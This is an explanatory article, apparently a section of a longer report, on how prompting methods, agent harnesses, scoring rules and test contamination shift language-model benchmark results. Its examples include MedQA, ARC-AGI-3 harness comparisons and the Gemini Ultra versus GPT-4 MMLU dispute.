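### Prompting studies since o1-preview

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the standard advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning. They gave eight models the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times per condition, and compared the instruction "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly.

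| Model | Type | Change in average score with "Think step by step" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | −3.3% |

The three reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to answer when told to think step by step. In their report's abstract, Meincke and colleagues call the benefit for reasoning models negligible.

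Even the gains for ordinary models are partly due to the baseline, a direct prompt that forbids explanation. Many ordinary models already write a short chain of thought if the user leaves the format open, so a tester who asks for just a letter may be suppressing reasoning that the model would have done without being asked. The plain five-example prompt of March 2023 suppressed reasoning in this way by allowing GPT-4 only a single token.

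Step-by-step reasoning also made answers more variable across the 25 repetitions, which average scores don't show. The models sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly every time. The number of questions answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other popular techniques have done no better on factual questions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a guide for life scientists later revised for 2026 models, collects results from many studies, including failures. Telling a model it was a physics expert left its GPQA Diamond score at about 30%, and expert roles made no significant difference on 2,410 MMLU questions. In another study, asking models to correct their own mathematics without tools did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The guide also lists a 36.3%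 loss of accuracy for o1-preview on a set of cognitive tasks, under the heading of chain of thought combined with a reasoning model.

Prompts still matter. In one of Romanov and Niederer's own tests, on identifying a laboratory protocol, accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when they put the task before the background material instead of after it. When they kept the worse order and asked the model to reflect on its answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 90% and Gemini 3.1 from 30% to 100%, but ChatGPT-5.4 rose only from 10% to 30%. These figures come from ten trials each of a single task, so the exact sizes mean little, but they show that a current model can fail completely under one prompt and succeed under another containing the same information.

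Medprompt's techniques also remain useful on weaker models. The guide cites 2024 work by Maharjan and colleagues, who used examples, chains of thought and voting to raise a model's MedQA score from 58.4% to 72.6%. This fits fairly well with the other results, in which the techniques help most when a model doesn't already reason well by itself but is strong enough to use them.

### Diagnosis in steps

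MedQA scores are now so high that the test can show little further improvement from prompting. A score of 96% leaves about 51 questions answered incorrectly, and the o1 paper suggests that the model may have reached the limit set by mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Newer medical benchmarks drop the multiple-choice format. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, grades a model's replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Microsoft built a benchmark in which the model has to gather the facts itself.

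Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, converted 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive cases. The journal picks such cases because they are hard and instructive. Each one runs as follows:

1. The diagnostician, either a model or a physician, reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. At each turn the diagnostician asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a final diagnosis.
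3. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the question or test would have revealed in a clinic. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case.
4. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.
5. A program adds up the cost, at $300 per visit plus a US price for each test.

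Step 3 uses invented results because, in the pilot studies, the gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, and the diagnostician could infer that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Physicians later reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none of those eight gave away the diagnosis.

The team then built MAI-DxO, an orchestrator (a program that runs a model through a fixed routine) in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors. The panel debates before each action. The ensemble version runs several panels separately, and another panel chooses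 the final diagnosis.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians (on 56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3, panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3, panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3, ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel raised the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 3.3 points, or about ten cases, which was not statistically significant. Only the ensemble raised o3's accuracy significantly, so more attempts helped a strong reasoning model most, as in the o1 study. The panel's gain was not significant for o4-mini either, but it was significant for every other model tested, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The average gain was 11 points. A scaffold can therefore still help a reasoning model, particularly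 one that starts with a lower score.

The panel made a much larger difference to cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With the plain prompt, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel raised toxins in the hospital as a possible cause in the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

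However, the plain prompt doesn't mention money. It tells the model to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis, while one member of the panel has the job of saving money. Adding a sentence about cost to the plain prompt might have produced part of the saving without a panel. Until someone tests that, it's hard to credit the whole saving to the five roles.

The physicians' score of 19.9% needs even more careful interpretation. All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. They had a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the journal's cases are available online. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. In effect, they were given a default evaluation, with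 no tools and one attempt, and compared with models that had elaborate elicitation. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also acknowledge that none of the patients were healthy, so the benchmark can't measure a diagnostician's false-positive rate.

### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. For agents, it largely determines what the model can see at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is the clearest recent example of how a harness affects a score. It consists of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Human testers could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

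On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The games and the model were the same, but the model's memory worked differently in each harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and in it Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called "compaction", replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

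OpenAI had already described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. Its researchers found in the logs that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

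OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models. ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are therefore more convincing, and they show an even larger gap:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
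| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Medprompt scored higher than a plain prompt but cost more, so a tester on a small budget could reasonably leave it out. The adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every setting, so an elicitation gap of 37 points remains under any budget that covers the Standard run.

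In the Standard harness, effort made a large difference. The score rose at each step from low to max, with smaller gains near the top, which fits the pattern that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes for reasoning time. In the adapter, effort hardly mattered because every score was close to the ceiling. The small differences there are probably not meaningful, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. The single run also makes it hard to interpret Astra's odd result in the Standard harness, where it did better with no reasoning than with a little.

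ARC Prize reports both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter figure is the relevant one if capability means the best score within a budget.

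A harness can also mislead researchers who study why models fail. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' reasoning logs with a correct strategy for each game to find where they went wrong. OpenAI says this analysis prompted its own investigation, which found the same confused play in Sol's logs but traced much of the confusion to the harness. A log shows that a model lost track of the game, but finding out why may require running the model again with different settings.

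### When a scaffold contains the solution

Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no information about the games. A developer can also write a harness that contains strategies for a particular benchmark, and the score then partly measures the developer's work. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that include knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

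The Decoder reports that in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A tester who had seen only the first game would have concluded that the model was very good at this kind of task. The experiment also suggests that Opus 4.6 could read the game screen and use the controls but had trouble working out an unfamiliar game.

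Results on the public games vary just as widely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists mostly unverified entries. It shows a score of 5.2% for OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution. A team of six fixed agent roles reached 38.1% for $18,000, while another entry reached 63.1% for $4,788. ARC Prize's "Human Intelligence Harness", into which its staff built as much human insight as they could, scored 95.3%. Not all of the entries isolate the effect of the scaffold, but they don't support the idea that more agents, tools or spending reliably raise a score.

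ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents, a vendor of an agent toolkit, claims 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. Anyone can tune a harness on the public games, whereas the official score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

Some harnesses let the model supply the task-specific part. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. No human wrote these strategies into the harness, so they are better evidence of Astra's ability than a hand-crafted solution would be. ARC Prize still attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human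 baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

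## How prompt choice changes comparisons between models

The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 gives every model the same interface, and public leaderboards usually use the same prompt for every model. But the same prompt can suit one model better than another. If S(a, e) > S(b, e), model a scored higher than model b under elicitation e, but model a may not be more capable, because another elicitation within the budget might raise model b's score by more than it raises model a's.

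Including solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score in 2023, but Nori and colleagues found a year later that they hindered o1-preview. Giving both models the same five examples would therefore have favoured GPT-4, while leaving them out would have favoured o1-preview, so neither prompt allows a neutral comparison.

### Six models under five prompting methods

The DSPy study by Aali and colleagues, first posted in November 2025, measured how much this matters on HELM's leaderboards. Four of its seven benchmarks were medical, and each of the six models answered under HELM's plain prompt, DSPy's version of that prompt, the same version with step-by-step reasoning, and prompts from two optimisers. Taking each model's best average, scores rose by about 6 points, but the gains were uneven:

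| Model | HELM's prompt | Best of the five | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The models stay in the same order on this overall average, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 23 points to 13. The order changes on five of the seven individual benchmarks. The two exceptions, HeadQA and MedBullets, both consist of medical exam questions, so they are the closest to MedQA.

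The clearest change was on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% under HELM's prompt and led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model had its best prompt. The largest swing was on MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value:

| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM's plain prompt | 34.0% | 21.0% |
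| DSPy's version of it | 33.4% | 20.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| Random search over examples | 34.7% | 34.1% |
| MIPROv2 | 34.3% | 34.7% |

With each model's best prompt, Claude scores 35.3% and o3 Mini scores 34.7%, which reverses HELM's ranking. But the difference is six questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The order also changes again between the last three rows. o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared, but the results don't show that Claude is better at medical calculation.

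The likely reason is that o3 Mini is a reasoning model, while Aali and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a non-reasoning model, and HELM's prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Both models received the same prompt, but probably only o3 Mini worked through the problem before answering.

Asking models to reason step by step removed most of this disadvantage and accounted for nearly all of the average gain across models and benchmarks. The step-by-step prompt was only 164 tokens longer than HELM's, while the optimisers' prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer on average.

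The models in the study are fairly old by now. The version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the newest model, Qwen3 4B, from August 2025. The only reasoning model gained the least, so asking for reasoning would probably change a leaderboard of current reasoning models less. Many of the changes in rank are also within the margin of error, as on MMLU-Pro, where o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 points behind.

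### Medical models against the models they came from

Comparisons between general and medical models raise the same problem. Developers often take an open general model, continue its training on biomedical text, and report that it does better on medical questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the models they came from, so each pair differed only in the medical training.

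The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately:

1. They took ten randomly generated prompt formats, one format written by hand, and ten sets of three solved examples.
2. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and kept the one with the highest score. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, they kept it and searched only over the examples.
3. They ran the chosen prompt on the test questions.
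4. They drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, with replacement, and computed the difference between the two models in each sample. This procedure is called a bootstrap.
5. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of those differences lay above zero, a loss if it lay below, and a tie otherwise.

| Type of question | Examples in the prompt | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
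| Medical knowledge | none | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | none | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Medical training led to more losses than wins in every row. The last row covers only 30 comparisons (8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses) because most of the clinical notes were too long to fit alongside examples.

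Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison less fairly, using the medical model's best prompt for both models. Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama 2 70B, had won none of its 11 comparisons on medical knowledge with three examples in the prompt, and had lost four. When Llama 2 had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt, Clinical-Camel won six of the 11 (54.5%) and lost none. Yet on one of the datasets, the two models' best prompts contained the same instruction and, apart from the examples, differed mainly in punctuation. One had "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while the other had it after three hash marks, followed by a colon.

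Ignoring sampling error made the medical models look better still. Without examples in the prompt, they won 9.0% of the comparisons on medical knowledge under the fair procedure. When the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and also counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 74.2%. The increase reflects both changes, so it overstates the effect of prompt choice alone. Jeong and colleagues also reviewed the nine papers that introduced these models and two medical image models, and found no statistical significance tests in any of them.

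Medical training may still give a small advantage on exams that prompts alone don't bring out. Light fine-tuning is also a form of elicitation. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a dataset's own training questions, the medical model won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. The study covers only open models, most based on Llama 2 or Llama 3, so it doesn't show what medical training did for a much stronger model such as Med-PaLM 2.

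### Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and the 90% mark

Two large companies had a similar dispute in December 2023 over scores on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the report that introduced the Gemini models, gave Gemini Ultra a score of 90.04% and called it the first model to exceed the human expert score of 89.8%. Its text compared this result with GPT-4's previous record of 86.4%.

The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a five-example prompt, under which Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Google obtained the 90.04% with a new method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 chains of reasoning per question. If the share of chains that agree on an answer is above a threshold, that answer counts. Otherwise the model's direct answer, without reasoning, counts instead. The team set the threshold for each model on validation questions, and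 also ran the method on GPT-4:

| Elicitation | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported by OpenAI) |
| Direct answer, in Google's comparison | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Medprompt+ | not published | 90.1% |

Gemini Ultra leads in only one row. Under five examples or a plain vote, GPT-4 is more than two points ahead.

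The five-point difference between the plain vote and the routed version is surprisingly large. The two methods give the same answer whenever the chains agree enough, so the whole difference comes from the other questions:

routed score − vote score = share of questions below the threshold × (accuracy of direct answers there − accuracy of the vote there)

If a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, Gemini Ultra's direct answers would have to be 25 percentage points more accurate on them than the answers it chose by vote. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from routing. Google suggests that chains of thought can lower accuracy when a model is inconsistent, but doesn't explain why this affected Gemini Ultra so much more than GPT-4.

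Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded on 12 December with a post reporting that GPT-4 scored 90.10% with Medprompt+, an extended version of Medprompt. The post described this as the highest score ever achieved on the full benchmark. Gemini Ultra's score was 90.04%. The difference of 0.06 points is about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and the margin of error on each score is about half a point. The two models were therefore tied under the methods their own backers had developed. Outsiders couldn't yet repeat Microsoft's result, because Medprompt+ used the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers, which OpenAI's public interface didn't provide at the time.

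GPT-4's scores on other benchmarks also depended on who tested it. On MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, Google measured 52.9% for GPT-4 with four examples, just under Gemini Ultra's 53.2%. Microsoft measured 68.42% for GPT-4 with no examples, which put it ahead of Gemini Ultra. Microsoft may have used a newer version of GPT-4, so prompting may not explain the whole difference. But a company has a reason to work harder to get the best performance from the model it wants to promote.

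### Reporting the best of several strategies

Prompt choice is less visible in Google's Med-PaLM papers. The researchers tried several prompting strategies on each medical benchmark and reported the highest score, a practice known as "choose best". Nori and colleagues compared Medprompt with those scores.

Choosing the best prompting strategy separately for each benchmark can raise a model's average score. On the five benchmarks for which this report gives Med-PaLM 2's results by strategy, the model averaged 80.6% with a five-example prompt, 80.5% with a vote over 11 chains of thought and 81.9% with ensemble refinement. Taking the best of the three results on each benchmark gives an average of 83.3%, which is 1.4 points higher than ensemble refinement alone.

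A hospital could validly use different strategies for different kinds of question if it chose them using practice questions. Choosing strategies by their test scores is a problem because it also selects for luck. Suppose three strategies are equally good, with a true accuracy of 90% on a benchmark of 100 questions. Each score then has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest of three independent scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. In practice the bias is smaller because the strategies are tested on the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

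This bias also affects the best-of-five figures from Aali and colleagues, but only slightly, because step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for 5.7 of the 6.1 points. Jeong and colleagues avoided it by using validation questions to choose their prompts.

### Formatting, and how testers score the answers

The punctuation in Clinical-Camel's prompt is one of many small details that researchers have found to affect scores. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, lists wording, templates and even minor spelling errors. Developers often announce new models without analysing this sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, the school science benchmark, where labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models. It also cites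 work by Voronov and colleagues, who found that no format was consistently best across models.

Hua and colleagues argue, however, that much of this sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, instead of using a written reply. On open questions, a program may check for exact wording and mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. A new prompt can change how a model phrases its answer without changing whether the answer is correct.

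To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the results in the usual way where possible, and again with a judge, a second language model that is given the correct answer and checks whether the reply matches it. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge.

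To measure how stable the rankings were, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. For K models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K (K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two prompts. With four models, an identical order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the results for four open models were:

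| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ARC-Challenge, the judge removed nearly all of the instability. A different judge model gave almost the same result there, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular judge. On MATH, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, which suggests that the problem is poor scoring rules, not rule-based scoring in general.

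The results on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level questions are harder to explain this way. The correlation of 0.50 is lower than the 0.6 that would result from swapping the top two models with each other and the bottom two with each other. Human annotators, not a scoring program, also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, the wording of the prompt changed whether the answer was right. Some of this may be guessing, because a model that doesn't know an answer can easily pick a different option when the wording changes.

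Using a judge also gives the model room to reason in a written reply, which log-likelihood scoring does not. Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore explanations on GPQA, so at least some replies presumably contained them. Part of the added stability may therefore come from better elicitation. Aali and colleagues found a similar pattern on MedCalc-Bench, where Qwen3 4B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three prompts without reasoning and 1.0 across three prompts with reasoning.

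The two studies are compatible because Hua and colleagues varied the wording and answer format, while Aali and colleagues varied whether the model reasoned and whether it saw examples. Rewording a prompt seems to matter little once the scoring is good, but letting an ordinary model reason can matter a lot.

Some of the gains on HELM may still come from scoring. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 40.4% to 55.8% when Aali and colleagues put HELM's instruction into DSPy's template, with no examples and no request for reasoning. Also asking for reasoning did not raise the score further. Llama may have answered more questions correctly, or it may only have stated more of its answers in a form that HELM's scoring program could read. Distinguishing the two would require reading the replies.

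A restricted answer format can also help a model. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, one of the medical models in the study by Jeong and colleagues, often refused to answer questions about clinical notes or gave irrelevant answers, and it lost all eight comparisons with its base model when neither was given examples. When the researchers restricted both models to the option letters, BioMedGPT-LM-7B won four comparisons, tied one and lost three.

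### Same prompt, best prompt or many prompts

There are three main policies for comparing models, and they can produce different winners. Here is an invented case with two models and four prompts, on a test large enough to ignore sampling error:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model a | 72% | 71% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 72% |
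| Model b | 60% | 78% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 78% |

A tester who uses the same prompt for both models will prefer model a in three cases out of four. Model a also has the higher average score, but model b scores higher when each model gets its best prompt.

Using the same prompt for every model takes little work, is easy to repeat, and stops testers from favouring one model with extra tuning. It is the right test for a company that has a working prompt and can't change it. The results are weak evidence of capability, particularly if the prompt leaves no room for reasoning, because such a prompt penalises ordinary models more than reasoning models.

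Using the best prompt for each model comes closest to measuring capability, provided that testers spend the same effort on every model and choose the prompts using questions that are not in the test. Clinical-Camel's six wins show what can happen when only one model gets that effort. The search can be inexpensive, as Aali and colleagues report that their most expensive optimisation run cost under $10. But giving each model the same number of trials may still be unfair, because the candidate prompts that a developer wrote for its own model may include none that suit a rival.

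Testers can also run many prompts and report the distribution of scores. Hua and colleagues cite a method by Polo and colleagues that estimates this distribution. The average indicates what score a user can expect without tuning the prompt, and the spread indicates how much a badly chosen prompt could lower it. But both depend on which prompts the tester includes. If most of them forbid reasoning, models that need to be asked to reason will have a low average, no matter how many prompts are used.

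The most defensible way to compare capability is to use the best prompt for each model under an equal budget, and to run a shared prompt as a check on the tuning. If the same model leads by a clear margin under both, the ranking is fairly secure. If the lead changes, as it did on MedCalc-Bench and between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, the tester should report both results and leave the ranking undecided.

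## What a higher elicited score does and does not show

Even a fair comparison between two models does not establish what a higher score means for either of them. GPT-4's higher score with Medprompt may reflect medical ability it already had, but it may also reflect facts supplied by the examples in the prompt, test questions it saw in training, or greater skill at exams than at medicine. If the medical ability is real, it may still do little to help a patient who types a question into a chatbot.

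### Did the examples reveal knowledge or supply it?

Medprompt takes its examples from MedQA's own training set. In the o1 paper, Nori and colleagues describe this step as retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching outside material that may help with a question and adding it to the prompt. Developers often use it to give a model information it lacks, such as recent news or a company's files. On this view, GPT-4 with Medprompt took an open-book exam, with access to up to 10,178 solved questions from the same sources as the test. With the propranolol example in the prompt, GPT-4 could answer the timolol question while knowing much less about beta blockers than it would otherwise need to.

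The way Medprompt builds its collection weakens this argument. GPT-4 wrote the explanations itself, so it could already produce most of the medical facts in them when given the relevant question. The answer key added only a yes or no for each explanation, unless GPT-4 was given the correct answers first, which the November paper leaves unclear. Even a yes or no can help, because filtering the explanations this way removes some of GPT-4's false claims and confirms some of its lucky guesses.

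The ablation suggests that the examples work mostly as cues, because retrieval added only 1.1 of Medprompt's 6.3 points. Given sampling error, retrieval's true share could be somewhat larger. GPT-4's own explanations also worked better than the clinicians', which would be surprising if the examples mainly supplied facts.

Later models have done well on MedQA without looking up similar questions. With no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0%. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with the same standard prompt they used for every model. These results don't show that GPT-4 could have done the same, because the newer models may know more medicine. Their developers may also have trained them on MedQA's public training questions, in which case the models would no longer need to look them up.

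A direct test would keep everything in Medprompt the same except the material it retrieves:

| Material in the prompt | Expected score if examples supply facts | Expected score if examples only cue the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest solved questions, as in Medprompt | highest | highest |
| Nearest solved questions on a different drug, disease and mechanism | lower | about the same |
| Solved questions from an unrelated specialty | lower | about the same |
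| The relevant textbook facts, with no solved questions | about the same | lower |

The test would have to be large, because the effect is small. If two prompts differ by δ, and exactly one of them gives the right answer on a share d of the questions, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With δ = 0.011 and d = 0.08, n is about 5,200. MedQA alone is too small, but MedQA and MedMCQA together have 5,456 questions.

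A tester could also take each question that GPT-4 gets right only with retrieved examples and ask the model for the key fact in a new conversation, for instance what propranolol can do to someone with asthma. If GPT-4 answers correctly, the examples only helped it use knowledge it already had.

Even if some examples supply facts, the score can still count as a measure of capability, because the definition rules out only the answers to the test questions and allows other material. But the 90.2% would then be the score of GPT-4 with a collection of solved questions, and the tester should list that collection in the budget.

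### Memorised test questions

MedQA has been public since 2020, so GPT-4 could have seen its questions in training. The March paper used a black-box check for memorisation, which had GPT-4 complete half-finished questions. It found no sign of memorisation, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge in the November paper that such a check can't rule it out. They also point to GPT-4's similar scores on licensing-exam questions behind a paywall, which are better evidence against memorisation, although paywalled questions can leak.

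Another check gave a more worrying result for GPT-4. Researchers hid one wrong option from each of a set of MMLU questions and asked the model to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact option 57% of the time, according to Nananukul and Kejriwal, who cite the work. Many different wrong answers would usually fit, so exact matches are hard to explain by reasoning alone. Six of Medprompt's nine medical test sets come from MMLU, though the 57% rate may not hold for those subjects.

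Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve current models in the opposite direction, showing each one only the four options and asking it to write the question. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. They used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a newer set of exam-preparation cases). Qwen 3.7 Plus, one of the strongest models, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

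A model may be able to infer a specific clinical question from its answer options, even though, as the paper states, the question can't be guessed by chance. Someone who sees only "apraclonidine, epinephrine, latanoprost, timolol" can tell that the question is probably about glaucoma drugs. The researchers' follow-up supports this explanation. Another model reviewed 120 successful reconstructions twice, and both reviews rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither review found a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt had told the models reconstructing the questions to write a minimal question without inventing details about the patient.

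The models also scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, 88.4% against 81.0%. This difference could arise even if they hadn't remembered the answers, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the association disappeared.

Their final check was closer to the one from March 2023. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 longer questions and asked for the rest, once naming the dataset and once not. The average overlap with the real text was 22.4 out of 100 when the prompt named the dataset and 22.3 when it didn't. Near-verbatim completions were rare in both cases, with 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 without it.

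So there is little sign that current models can recite these benchmarks. But a model could forget the wording of a question and still remember that the answer to the one about the breathless smoker is timolol. *MedFact* (2025) ran a half-text check on its new benchmark of Chinese medical texts, found negligible overlap for every model tested, and concluded that the models had not seen the texts before. That conclusion is probably right for a new benchmark, but models could produce the same result on an old one that they had seen but couldn't recite.

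Exams newer than the model avoid the problem. GPT-4 Turbo came out before the Japanese licensing exam of February 2024, so it can't have trained on those questions. It scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt. The gain of 5.4 points is about 15 of the 275 questions, and its margin of error is about 5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. This is weak evidence, but the gain is close to the 6.3-point gain on MedQA.

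Possible memorisation also casts more doubt on the 90.2% score than on the improvement from elicitation. If GPT-4 remembered the answer to a question, it should often have given that answer under the plain prompt too. Memorisation could explain the improvement only if examples and written reasoning help GPT-4 recall answers it can't otherwise recall, which is possible.

### Exam technique

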